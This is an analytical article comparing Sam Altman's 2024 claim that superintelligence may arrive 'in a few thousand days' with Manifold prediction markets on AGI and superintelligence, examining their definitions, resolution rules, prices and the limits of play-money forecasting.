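# Sam Altman's "superintelligence in a few thousand days" and Manifold's markets on superintelligence

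## What did Altman claim, and what dates does it allow?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay posted on his personal website on 23 September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". Superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), usually means AI that clearly exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. It is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

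Manifold is a prediction market site that Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded in December 2021. Its users write questions about the future and bet on the answers, mostly in play money, and the current odds serve as a running forecast. Some of these questions are about whether superintelligence will arrive by dates within the period Altman seemed to have in mind. Comparing them with his claim takes some care because betting requires stricter wording than he used.

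### The argument of the post

Altman begins by predicting that in "the next couple of decades" people will do things their grandparents would have taken for magic. He credits past progress less to any change in human brains than to the knowledge and tools that societies accumulate, and he expects AI to add to these. He then predicts superintelligence on the grounds that deep learning worked, it "got predictably better with scale", and people put more and more resources into it.

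In deep learning, the method behind current AI, developers train large networks of simple computing units on data, adjusting the connections until the network's predictions improve. Altman's argument depends on deep learning getting "predictably" better. Losey, a lawyer whose commentary *Can AI Really Save the Future?* quotes nearly the whole essay, traces this point to a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues. They found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its computing power, data and size. A company can therefore estimate how well a bigger model will predict text before spending the money to build it.

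However, the curve doesn't show how low the error must fall before a system is superintelligent, meaning better than the best humans at nearly everything. Altman doesn't try to establish this, and treats the gap as a matter of effort ("we will solve the remaining problems"). His argument therefore supports continued progress towards superintelligence much better than it supports a date. The few thousand days are the judgement of a well-placed insider, and the post gives no calculation for them.

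Altman also says that progress depends on "compute, energy, and human will", and that without enough chips and power plants AI would stay scarce and expensive. Losey cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, that developers could scale up training about 10,000-fold by 2030, with power supply the main constraint after that. If Epoch AI is right, the easiest scaling will end at about the date given by the shortest reading of Altman's phrase. If superintelligence came later, it would have to depend more on better methods.

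### What Altman committed himself to

The key sentence starts with "It is possible", so Altman claimed only that superintelligence could arrive in a few thousand days. If three thousand days pass and nobody has built one, he won't have been wrong, just as a forecaster who calls rain possible tomorrow hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

The claim still sets Altman against anyone who thinks superintelligence by the 2030s is out of the question, and his exclamation mark suggests he meant more than a one-in-a-million chance. But his words would fit either a 10% chance or a 70% chance, which are very different forecasts.

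To bet on Altman's claim, traders need a date and a test for declaring YES or NO. A trader who gives superintelligence a 10% chance by the end of 2032 agrees with what Altman literally wrote, but she should still bet NO if the market puts the chance at 25%. So low odds would not show that traders reject his statement, and a NO at the deadline would not refute it. Both would count against the stronger claim that readers can easily take from it, that superintelligence will *probably* arrive in that time.

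"It may take longer" also removes the latest date from the window. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, concluded from these words that Altman wanted to give a rough timetable, not a firm date. Altman hedges every part of the sentence except the end, "confident we'll get there", which has no date, so even a century without superintelligence would not prove it wrong.

Altman's "we" most naturally means humanity. In the lines just before, "we" are the people who, over thousands of years, worked out how to turn sand into computer chips. A superintelligence built by one of OpenAI's rivals would therefore prove Altman right just as much as one built by OpenAI.

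### Counting the days

Forecasts this long are rarely given in days, and the unit makes it harder to see how far off the dates are. The dates below are counted from the day of the post.

| Days after 23 September 2024 | Date | Share of the wait over by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 | 27% |
| 4,000 | 6 September 2035 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 2 June 2038 | 16% |

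By 6 December 2026, 804 days had passed. Even on the shortest of these readings, 1,196 were still to come.

Journalists disagreed about how many thousands make "a few". Morris (2024), in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, used a range of 2,000 to 5,000 days, or 5.5 to just under 14 years, and called the phrase "pretty open-ended". Siegler asked ChatGPT, which took the phrase to mean exactly 3,000 days and answered 11 December 2032. (That is a day later than in the table, apparently because ChatGPT counted from 24 September.) Siegler thought 3,000 was the minimum and would have allowed anything short of 10,000, which extends the range to February 2052. Al-Sibai, in Futurism's *Sam Altman Invents Bizarre New Unit of Time*, used a dictionary's range of two to eight for "a few" and got five to 21 years. VentureBeat converted only one thousand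 days, about 2.7 years, and compared that with the five years it said most experts give, which makes the forecast sound much nearer than "a few thousand" can reasonably mean.

The longest readings also look strained. In his first line, Altman used "a couple of decades" for the broad changes he expects. Twenty years is about 7,300 days, and he presumably meant something shorter when he switched to days for superintelligence.

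He came close to confirming this in November 2024. In an interview for Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), Garry Tan, the start-up investor's head, asked him about the prediction. Altman called it "our hope, our guess". He said he could see a path on which the progress of the previous three years continues for another three, six or nine, and he put nine years at around 3,500 days. Nine years is closer to 3,300 days, and he added "or whatever" to both figures, so they are rough. Still, they put the nine-year case in late 2033 or early 2034, which makes 3,000 days a fair middle reading of his prediction and 5,000 a generous one.

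Altman's forecast in the interview also depends heavily on the pace holding. He allowed that OpenAI might hit "some unexpected wall" or be missing something. He expected a system "quite capable of doing a lot of things" at the end of the nine years, which is much less than most people mean by superintelligence.

### What he meant by superintelligence

Altman doesn't define "superintelligence". He describes AI systems good enough to help build their successors and to "make scientific progress across the board", but says only that they will come "further down the road". He also lists "fixing the climate", a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" as triumphs that will "eventually" become commonplace. None of these works as a test for superintelligence. A superintelligence might exist for years before anyone founds a space colony, and an AI that speeds up science doesn't have to be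 better than the best scientists at everything they do.

Readers defined "superintelligence" in different ways. Siegler took it to be more or less a new name for AGI, with less baggage. Morris took it to mean going beyond human intellectual abilities, perhaps far beyond. VentureBeat used a phrase from earlier OpenAI statements, "vastly smarter than humans". The date anyone gives depends heavily on the definition they use. Someone using Siegler's could say that superintelligence has arrived when someone using VentureBeat's, looking at the same machine, would say it has not.

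The best guide to how Altman uses the word "superintelligence" is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he signed with his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sixteen months before the 2024 post. It describes superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It also calls it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The two descriptions don't quite match, because a system could beat experts in most fields but fall short in some that matter, and whether that is "dramatically" beyond AGI depends on how one defines AGI. But the ten-year forecast is more concrete than anything in the 2024 post, and one could at least begin to check it.

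Ten years from the statement of 22 May 2023 is 22 May 2033, which is day 3,163 on the count from Altman's later post. TechSpot thought the 2024 version sounded more optimistic than OpenAI's earlier talk of ten years, but complained that it was vague. The dates are weak evidence either way, since 3,000 days ends about five months before the older date and 4,000 days ends more than two years after it. The wording also changed little, from "conceivable" to "possible". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, compared the two passages and judged the new one no crazier than the old. That seems right, because the main change was from counting in years to counting in days.

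### How a Manifold question works

Any Manifold user can write a question, set its resolution criteria (the conditions under which the answer will be YES or NO), and choose a closing date for the betting. Other users then buy YES or NO shares with mana (Ṁ), the site's play money. New users get Ṁ1,000 free, and nobody can turn mana into cash. At resolution, each share on the correct side pays Ṁ1, and the others pay nothing. A YES share at Ṁ0.25 therefore corresponds to a probability of 25%, and people call this percentage the question's price.

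Suppose a question is priced at 25% and a trader believes the true chance is 40%. She spends Ṁ100 at that price and gets 400 YES shares. If the answer turns out to be YES, she collects Ṁ400, a profit of Ṁ300; if it is NO, she loses her Ṁ100. By her estimate, she gains 0.4 × 400 − 100 = Ṁ60 on average. A trader who puts the chance at 10% would willingly take the other side. He pays Ṁ0.75 for each NO share, so 400 shares cost him Ṁ300, and by his estimate he gains 0.9 × 400 − 300 = Ṁ60 on average.

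She gets all 400 shares only if other users have left enough standing offers to trade at 25%. Otherwise she buys from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as she buys. In an example from an older version of Manifold's documentation, Ṁ100 on YES at 50% buys about 150 shares instead of 200, after fees. The price comes to reflect traders' opinions because those who think it is too low can profit by buying YES, which raises it, and those who think it is too high can profit by buying NO, which lowers it. If a question has little mana behind it, one large bet can move the price a long way. Traders can also sell before the question resolves, so a bet on the 2030s can pay off much sooner if other people change their minds.

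The person who writes a Manifold question normally settles it too, and may use personal judgement. Manifold's moderators overturn a result only in exceptional circumstances, though the company runs some questions itself, such as *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*. An author can also extend the closing date, or settle at a percentage if the right answer seems to lie between YES and NO. These rules give authors a lot of power over questions about superintelligence. Altman didn't define the term, so the author has to write a definition and will usually decide whether some future system has met it.

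## What would count as superintelligence on Manifold, and by when?

Repeated searches found no Manifold question based on Altman's "few thousand days", so the questions compared here are about superintelligence in general. The information about them comes from saved copies of their pages, some of which are more than a year old.

A few questions do mention Altman, but for other reasons. Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align ...* is about OpenAI's July 2023 goal of working out within four years how to make a superintelligence safe. Its author can settle it from what OpenAI's leaders say, and gives an interview with Altman as an example, so nobody has to decide whether a machine is superintelligent. A Manifold question on AGI by 2030 includes Altman in a summary of expert opinion, but it only requires an AI "comparable to a skilled human generalist",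 which is well short of superintelligence.

### RemNi's dated series

The closest match to Altman's forecast is a set of ten questions by the user RemNi. They share one definition and have deadlines a year apart, from "Will we get ASI before 2027?" to "Will we get ASI before 2036?" Each resolves YES if a superintelligence is "created and publicly announced" before 1 January of the year in its title.

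These deadlines cover most of Altman's window. The first deadline after 2,000 days is "before 2031". The "before 2033" deadline falls three weeks after 3,000 days, so that question is the best proxy for a middle reading of his phrase. The last question, "before 2036", covers 4,000 days, but no question in the series extends to 5,000.

The full definition appears in Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?*. RemNi first describes ASI as AI that "surpasses the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains", and gives creativity in science, social skills and general wisdom as examples. By the end of the same paragraph, RemNi requires ASI to be "distinctly superior to the best human brains in every field" and adds emotional intelligence to the examples.

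Those are different tests. An AI could beat everyone at science, law, business and writing novels, but be slightly worse than the best therapists at noticing when a patient is holding something back. It would pass the first test, because "virtually all" allows one exception, but fail the second. The comparison group also differs, since "humans" could mean typical humans but "the best human brains" could not. If AI passes the harder test two years after the easier one, two of the ten questions will resolve differently depending on which test is used.

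The mismatch probably comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has defined superintelligence in two ways. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". RemNi's first sentence joins the 2014 wording to the 1998 examples, and the last sentence loosely rewrites the 1998 definition. The overlap is too close to be chance, though RemNi doesn't credit Bostrom and may have picked up the phrases second-hand.

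RemNi's "every field" drops Bostrom's "practically" and "virtually", which allowed for exceptions. Bostrom also wanted a wide margin ("much smarter", "greatly exceeds"), while an AI could satisfy RemNi's "surpasses" by being only slightly better than people. A judge who followed Bostrom would excuse the AI's weakness in therapy but expect it to be far better than people in nearly every other field. That seems the most sensible reading of RemNi's paragraph, though the rules don't require it.

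### Who announces it, and who decides?

RemNi also requires a public announcement but doesn't say who has to make it. If a company built a superintelligence in November 2030, used it privately and announced it in February 2031, "before 2031" should resolve NO and "before 2032" YES. Altman wrote only that "we will have superintelligence", so November 2030 would arguably count under his wording.

A company could also announce that a system is superintelligent when it isn't. RemNi's rule partly guards against this, because the announcement has to concern "such a system", meaning one that fits the definition. But someone other than RemNi will have to check whether it does.

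Manifold users normally resolve the questions they create, but RemNi, who created *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and its "sister markets", has deleted their account. Traders learned of this in the spring of 2025 from a notice in that question's comments. The notice proposed that all these markets copy the result of another question, about when an AI will pass a demanding Turing test (in which judges converse with a machine and a human and try to tell which is which). A moderator later began collecting notes on how to resolve "all of these markets created by the deleted user RemNi", according to another comment on the question.

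In November 2025 a moderator called Stralor added a rule to RemNi's AGI series, which is visible in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*. Moderators will first check another user's question, Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. If it resolves NO for a given year and every earlier year, RemNi's question for that year also resolves NO. If it resolves YES, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty". That question's creator wants to capture "truly human-level intelligence" and avoid a YES "on a technicality", but also calls the definition of AGI "a work in progress", so the rule ties RemNi's loose definition to an unfinished one.

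The latest saved copy of the superintelligence series dates from 17 April 2025, before Stralor's edit, and moderators may have added a similar rule there since. Half of the rule would apply even without such an edit. RemNi defines ASI as going beyond AGI, so a year that ends without AGI must also end without ASI. The other half would help little, because moderators couldn't tell from a YES on AGI whether a system is better than the best humans in every field.

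Losing the author probably makes YES harder to reach. In a reply on the AGI question, someone who appears to be RemNi said they hadn't found criteria that "really clicks with me yet" and planned to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means. This suggests RemNi might have gone along with a shift in public opinion. One trader expected the moderators to be "predictably more conservative", and the little evidence available fits that. In February 2026 Nature published an article arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence, and a trader posted it as a reason for YES, but the question was still open in May. RemNi's AGI questions have the same "created and publicly announced" rule, so an outside expert's claim in Nature evidently wasn't enough.

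### Votes, surveys and thresholds

Steve Sokolowski, another Manifold user, thinks it is a mistake to let one person choose the criteria, and tries to do without a definition. Manifold users vote every month on whether "weak" AGI exists, where "weak" means only that the system needn't be able to handle physical objects. A second monthly poll, on superintelligence, was due to start in September 2024, the month of Altman's post. Sokolowski's Manifold question resolves NO if seven months pass after YES first outnumbers NO in the AGI poll without the same happening in the superintelligence poll. Otherwise it resolves YES, even if voters illogically recognise superintelligence first.

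This avoids arguments over the question's wording, but voters still have to decide what superintelligence means. One may use Bostrom's definition, while another may count a chatbot that is cleverer than she is. The voters are also a self-selected group, and some may have bet mana on the result. When Sokolowski wrote the question, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed, and he projected from the trend that they would be a majority by February 2025. Because the question measures the gap between two majorities, the answer could be the same whether both formed in 2027 or in 2045, so it can't show whether superintelligence will arrive within Altman's few thousand days.

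Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* also depends on a six-month gap between AGI and ASI. But it also requires the superintelligence to cause significant and disruptive change in society, politics or the environment within six months of the first AGI.

Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur ...* relies on expert opinion instead of a vote of Manifold users. The possible answers are each year from 2023 to 2040, "some year after 2040" and never. The market resolves when a reputable survey shows that at least 51% of active, published AI researchers agree. Researchers may choose a year before the survey, so a 2036 survey could set the date as 2031, and traders might wait years for a result.

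The market is unclear about what the researchers have to agree on. Its title refers to a "superintelligent, fairly general AI", but the definition asks only for a system "surpassing majority human intellect in most or all fields". That is a very low bar, since a decent amateur is better than most people at chess, tax law or organic chemistry. The settlement rule requires agreement "on the existence of AGI" and doesn't mention superintelligence. One trader, Samuel Nihoul, complained that the author had defined AGI and put "superintelligent" in front of it. A user who seems to be the author replied that the two ideas are separate, because a child has general intelligence without being very intelligent. That distinction is fair, but the definition would still include an AI that no expert in any field would find impressive.

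Other users define superintelligence much more strictly. In Manifold's *ASI when? and What Civilization in year 3000?*, an ASI must surpass the collective intelligence of corporations and nations, a higher standard than beating the best individual in every field. The only answer options are before 2100, between 2100 and 3000, and never. The question's creator doesn't expect to resolve it for centuries and recommends against treating it as a serious forecast.

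The Manifold user M_C asked *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?* The question lists thresholds of about 200, 250, 460 and 2,280, the last being ten times what M_C gives as the highest IQ on record. IQ can't be multiplied like height, because a score measures how rare someone's performance is among other people, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive. Nobody could calibrate a test that far out, and a score of 2,280 has no meaning. The question also couldn't settle when superintelligence arrives, because M_C asked how people *should* define it and planned to close the question before 2026.

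At the other extreme, Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* is to be resolved by "Justice Stewart's criterion". Potter Stewart was the US Supreme Court judge who declined to define hard-core pornography in 1964 and wrote "I know it when I see it". The criterion openly leaves the decision to the judgment of the market's creator, who promises not to bet on the question, which removes one reason for distrust. RemNi's moderators may also end up relying on their own judgment, even though they have a longer definition.

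MalachiteEagle avoids the problem by asking about a process. Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* resolves YES on strong evidence that AI has reached AGI and entered a rapid cycle of improving itself. AI doesn't have to become superintelligent by the deadline, but it must clearly be heading that way, and a brief jump past human level followed by a plateau would not be enough. MalachiteEagle lists several kinds of evidence that might count:

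- a broad consensus of experts that a breakthrough heralds superintelligence or something close to it;
- clear reports of AI systems improving themselves, for instance by training on data they generated, with or without limited human help;
- a series of models in which each is more capable than all the people and AIs that produced the one before;
- unprecedented effects on society that are directly due to AI at or beyond the level of AGI.

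This question could resolve YES even if all of RemNi's resolved NO. The reverse could happen if developers reached superintelligence through steady human effort, without an intelligence explosion.

### How would an uneven AI fare?

A system that is brilliant at some work and poor at other work is a good test of these rules. For example, an AI might prove a famous mathematical conjecture that experts had been stuck on for decades, using a construction none of them had thought of.

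Suppose the same AI scores 40% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. That would be a huge advance, since the best agent scored only 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test. But on most projects it would still fall short of an ordinary competent professional, let alone the best.

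That is a clear NO by RemNi's definition. The proof is strong evidence of scientific creativity, at least in mathematics, but a system that loses to freelancers most of the time does not meet the "every field" requirement. It almost certainly fails "virtually all domains" too. The index counts projects, not domains, so the failures might be concentrated in a few trades, but 60% is a lot to attribute to the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows. Neither result is much evidence about social skills or emotional intelligence.

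The question about AI researchers could get the opposite answer. The imagined AI may well meet the question's definition, "surpassing majority human intellect in most or all fields", because an AI that loses to a professional illustrator may still draw better than most people. But a yes would also depend on the survey, and researchers with a stricter idea of superintelligence could easily say no.

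Sokolowski's polls don't settle the case, for a similar reason. Both achievements are purely mental, so the exemption for physical work doesn't matter, and the result depends on whether voters give more weight to the proof or to the botched freelance jobs. The author who relies on Justice Stewart's criterion has to make the same judgment alone.

MalachiteEagle's question is also open, but the missing evidence is different. One would expect a quick rise from 2.5% to 40% early in an intelligence explosion, but also if human researchers were making good progress with bigger computers. To tell these apart, someone would have to show how much of the improvement came from AI working on AI, and whether it was speeding up.

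The requirement to outstrip corporations and nations gives the easiest answer, which is NO, because any firm that can hire competent freelancers would still do better on most of the projects. M_C's thresholds give no answer because no IQ test has a score for proving a famous conjecture or for then failing to deliver usable drawings to a client.

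## What did the prices say, and how much weight can they bear?

In April 2025, traders on RemNi's questions put a 47% chance on superintelligence before 2033, the deadline closest to 3,000 days. The table gives prices for the series on three dates. The April prices come from two saved copies of the "before 2031" page on Manifold. The June prices, the latest available, come from a list on the page for Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?*. That list leaves out the last question in the series.

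| Superintelligence before | 5 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 7 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| 2029 | 12% | 13% | 19% |
| 2030 | 18% | 24% | 23% |
| 2031 | 32% | 33% | 31% |
| 2032 | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| 2033 | 50% | 47% | 44% |
| 2034 | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| 2035 | 60% | 54% | 51% |
| 2036 | 69% | 59% | – |

### Reading Altman's window off the prices

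Altman's dates fall between these deadlines, but a straight line between neighbouring prices gives a fair estimate. On the 17 April prices, the chance rises from 24% at the start of 2030 to 33% a year later. Two thousand days end on 16 March 2030, a fifth of the way through the year, so the estimate is 24 + 0.2 × 9, or about 26%. The same method gives 47% for 3,000 days and 57% for 4,000.

Five thousand days end in June 2038, after the last deadline. The chance of superintelligence by then should be at least 59%, because a later deadline can't lower the chance. It should be no more than about 78%, the price of AGI before 2039, because superintelligence requires AGI under RemNi's definition.

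Taking "a few thousand days" to mean 4,000 days rather than 2,000 therefore adds 31 points to the estimate. The estimate for 3,000 days differed by only 5 points between the 5 April prices (49%) and the June ones (44%). Two people who agree completely about AI could look at the same page on the same day and put the odds at one in four or at better than even, depending on how many days they think the phrase means.

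The prices are much less informative about single years, and the most likely year shifts too much to plan around. Subtracting each price from the next gives the chance that superintelligence arrives in a particular year. On the 5 April prices, the most likely year was 2030, at 14%. On the 17 April prices it was 2029, at 11%, and on the June prices 2028 and 2031 tied at 9%.

The series also implies a surprisingly long gap between AGI and superintelligence. In a comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, the trader AkramChoudhary noted that the even-odds date was in 2028 for AGI and 2033 for superintelligence, and asked why the gap should be five years. He thought AGI would attract huge investment and automate AI research, so one year might be enough. Another trader replied that shortages of data, computing power or energy could slow progress, but agreed that five years looked too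 long.

The April prices show that the market disagreed with him. If traders had been sure that superintelligence would come one year after AGI, they would have priced superintelligence before 2030 at 48%, the same as AGI before 2029, but they priced it at 24%. Part of the difference may be because RemNi required superiority "in every field", a standard an AI could fail to meet for years after it had taken over most research.

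### How far did the prices move?

The two April columns, twelve days apart, show the price of superintelligence before 2036 falling ten points and the price of superintelligence before 2030 rising six. These may not be real moves over that period, because a saved page can show old prices, especially for the other questions it lists. The page's own question, "before 2031", went from 32% on Manifold on 5 April to 33% on 17 April, and gained one trader.

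A 23 February 2025 copy of Manifold's *ASIL-qualified Rust by 2030*, a market about a safety certificate for programming tools, lists superintelligence before 2027 at 18% and before 2029 at 38%. Six weeks later, RemNi's prices for those deadlines were 6% and 12%. Either traders cut their estimates by about two-thirds or the list was out of date. *Forecasting AGI*, an essay from February 2025, provides some support for a real fall. It reported that Manifold put the chance of AGI before 2028 at about 50%, and by 5 April RemNi's question on that was at 33%. However, the essay may have relied on a different question.

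The later evidence on AGI is firmer because it comes from each question's own page. AGI before 2028 was at 33% in the June 2025 list. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was at 15% on 29 October and again on 9 May 2026. AGI before 2029 fell from 48% in June 2025 to 25% on Manifold in late November, then rose to 29% by 18 April 2026.

The cause of the fall is unclear. Stralor's rule for settling the AGI questions dates from 2 November, so it can't explain a price of 15% four days earlier. One trader on the October page wrote that informed people may have expected AGI by the end of the decade "for a few months, but certainly not anymore". This comment fits a change of mind about AI, but the trader doesn't link the change to any event.

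These falls make the June 2025 prices for superintelligence look dated. If the "before 2028" and "before 2029" prices had kept the same ratio to the AGI prices, they would have dropped from 10% and 19% to around 5% and 11% by spring 2026.

Price changes for the 2030s deadlines, which matter more for Altman, are harder to determine. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, last updated on 26 June 2026, collects forecasts from Manifold and another site, Metaculus. It lists a 74% chance of AGI before 2036, close to RemNi's 77% a year earlier. But it also lists a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, more than twice the price on Manifold's page seven weeks before, so it may be using old prices or different questions. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that Manifold traders saw about a 50% chance of AGI before 2036. If that is right, the chance of superintelligence before 2036 should have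 been below 50%.

MalachiteEagle's question on an intelligence explosion before 2035 moved the other way, from 59% in January 2025 to 78% at the end of October. In those ten months the number of traders rose from 12 to 15, and total trading rose from Ṁ560 to Ṁ685. One person trading Ṁ125 could have caused the entire rise. The October price was also higher than the 74% that RemNi's traders had given in June for AGI before 2035, even though an intelligence explosion, as MalachiteEagle defines it, requires AGI.

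### Few traders and a long wait

By 17 April 2025, 63 users had traded about Ṁ15,000 in total on RemNi's question about superintelligence before 2031. That is an average of roughly Ṁ240 each, less than a quarter of what Manifold gives every new user. Questions that settle soon attract far more trading. Two months before its deadline, Manifold's question on AGI before 2026 had 341 traders and Ṁ290,000 of trading.

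Play money is probably a smaller problem than it sounds. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, which use real money, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, according to The Information. In June 2025, RemNi's traders had given a 14% chance of AGI from any developer before 2027. The questions differ, since a company can announce AGI without convincing a moderator, but the play-money price looks close to the real-money prices.

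The long wait is a bigger problem. Suppose a trader in April 2025 thought the 47% for superintelligence before 2033 should be 40%. She could buy NO shares for Ṁ0.53 that were worth Ṁ0.60 to her, an expected gain of 13%. But NO can't pay out until January 2033, so she would expect to earn about 1.6% a year. If she found the same error on a question that settled in a month, she would expect to earn 13% in that month. She could sell early, but would make a profit only if other traders came to agree with her.

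In RemNi's AGI series on 17 April, AGI before 2038 was at 79% and AGI before 2039 was at 78%. These prices were inconsistent, because anything that happens before 2038 also happens before 2039. A trader could have profited from the mistake without knowing anything about AI, by buying NO on the earlier deadline for about Ṁ0.21 and YES on the later one for about Ṁ0.78. At least one of them must pay Ṁ1, which guaranteed a profit of about Ṁ0.01, though the trader might have had to wait until 2038 to collect it.

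This distorts small prices most. In February 2026, Manifold's question on when most AI researchers will agree that superintelligence exists still had 2023 at 0.7%, 2024 at 1.9% and 2025 at 3%. These prices aren't necessarily wrong, because a future survey could pick a past year. But a survey that picked 2023 would astonish almost everyone, and a trader who bet against that year would make at most 0.7%, perhaps after waiting until the 2040s. Traders in RemNi's market gave superintelligence before 2027 a 6% chance, which may have been too high for the same reason.

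Some traders also expect superintelligence to kill everyone, in which case they could never spend their winnings. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that prediction markets can't reward people for correctly forecasting an event that prevents the payout. A trader might give superintelligence before 2033 a 50% chance and think it would wipe out humanity one time in five. She would then have a 40% chance of surviving to collect on YES and a 50% chance of collecting on NO. Only those cases matter to her bet, so she should pay no more than 40/90, or 44%, for YES, which is six points below her actual estimate.

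Manifold's users know about this problem. Commenting on the question about AI researchers, the trader IsaacKing pointed out that anyone who expects extinction should bet on "some year after 2040", because most scenarios in which people survive fall under that answer. Another user replied that traders can profit before extinction by selling to someone more worried than they are. Reselling helps those traders, but the last buyer still has nobody to sell to.

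Fear of doom from superintelligence is common enough to matter, at least among the few people who bet on such things. On 4 November 2025, the four answers with superintelligence before 2100 in Manifold's market *ASI when? and What Civilization in year 3000?* totalled 77%, including 34 percentage points on "doom". Only 13 people had traded, and the doom could come at any time before the year 3000.

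### Betting on the judge

A price also reflects traders' guesses about how whoever resolves the market will apply its rules. The AI researcher Jacob Pfau has guessed that 66% of Manifold's AI questions are significantly ambiguous. RemNi's series fits that impression because it gives two different tests in one paragraph and has no author to choose between them.

The moderator dreev, who was collecting notes on how to settle RemNi's questions, told traders that he was "betting heavily on NO" for AGI in the next few years. He admitted the conflict of interest and said he leaned towards an easier test so that nobody could accuse him of bias. He thought superintelligence would be simple to recognise because it would mean "incomprehensible machine gods" that either killed everyone or cured death. The trader Dulaman correctly objected that RemNi's definition is clearly nothing like that. An AI could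 be better than the best humans in every field and still need decades of clinical trials to cure ageing.

Suppose a trader gives a 60% chance that some AI will meet RemNi's definition before 2033, and a 78% chance that the moderators will then agree that it has. She should price the question at 0.60 × 0.78, or 47%, which was its price in April. A trader who fully trusted the moderators would choose the same price if he thought such an AI only 47% likely. The two disagree by 13 points about what Altman was predicting, and the price can't show which of them is typical.

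Moderators could also cancel the questions and return everyone's stakes. One trader warned that clawing back profits years later "makes the site worse". The risk of cancellation gives people another reason not to bet against a wrong price.

### Does Manifold's record help?

Manifold calls itself "very well calibrated" and says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so people usually check calibration by grouping questions by price. If 300 questions were at 30%, about 90 of them should resolve YES, and an error of 4 points would mean 78 or 102. Manifold also says it beat every other prediction market platform on the 2022 US midterm elections and roughly matched the statistical forecasting site FiveThirtyEight.

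That is a good record, but elections have polls, a fixed date and results that almost everyone accepts, and superintelligence has none of these. An average over thousands of questions can also hide a large error on one subject. A site could be within 4 points overall but off by 30 points on AI in the 2030s.

The record can't include many distant questions yet, and those it does include will be skewed toward YES for a while. A question about superintelligence before 2033 can resolve YES at any time but can't resolve NO until 2033, so any question of this kind that settles early will have resolved YES. Even when all ten of RemNi's questions have settled, they will count for little more than one test, because all ten answers depend on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrived in mid-2032, the first six would resolve NO and the other four YES.

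Professional forecasters don't offer a clear alternative. In 2026 Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes, published its forecasters' even-odds dates for superintelligence: 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Manifold's April 2025 date, the end of 2033, falls within that range, but so would almost any date in the 2030s. Three of the five forecasters think 3,000 days is more likely than not to be enough, while one would need more than twice that long to give even odds.

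## How was the claim received, and what has Altman said since?

Most critics of Altman's post in September and October 2024 objected to his wording, his motives or his faith in scaling, and didn't offer their own date for superintelligence. Only the objection about scaling bears directly on when it will arrive.

### Vagueness and salesmanship

Al-Sibai, at Futurism, translated "a few thousand days" as "an indeterminate number of years" and pointed out that Altman had hedged even that estimate. Siegler noted that a vaguer timeline helps Altman by lowering his risk of under-delivering.

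In Altman's defence, he didn't know the date and didn't pretend to. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence could come in six years or in fourteen would mislead people by naming 2032. But he could have expressed his uncertainty as probabilities that readers could check, such as a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2035.

Other critics thought he was selling something. TechSpot noted that OpenAI was trying to raise $6 to $6.5 billion at the time, and suggested this might have prompted the post. The round closed about a week later. Karpf (2024), in *It’s Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word*, an essay for The Atlantic, put it at $6.6 billion and noted that OpenAI reportedly burned through $7 billion a year. He argued that the company's main product was "stories", and gave Altman's post as an example. The computer scientist Grady Booch, quoted in BGR's *‘I am so freaking tired of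 all the AI hype’* (2024), complained that such hype had "no basis in reality" and served to "inflate valuations". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, called the post "a sales piece, not a work of science". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024), which reported his comment, remarked that the post hadn't seemed to claim to be science.

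Siegler instead thought the timing had to do with the UN General Assembly, which was about to open its annual debate. He read the post mainly as an appeal to governments to help provide the power and other resources that AI needs.

A forecast is weaker evidence when the forecaster has a motive to sell, though it may still be true. If Altman would have written the same sentence whether he privately expected superintelligence in 2032 or in 2060, readers learn little from it about the date.

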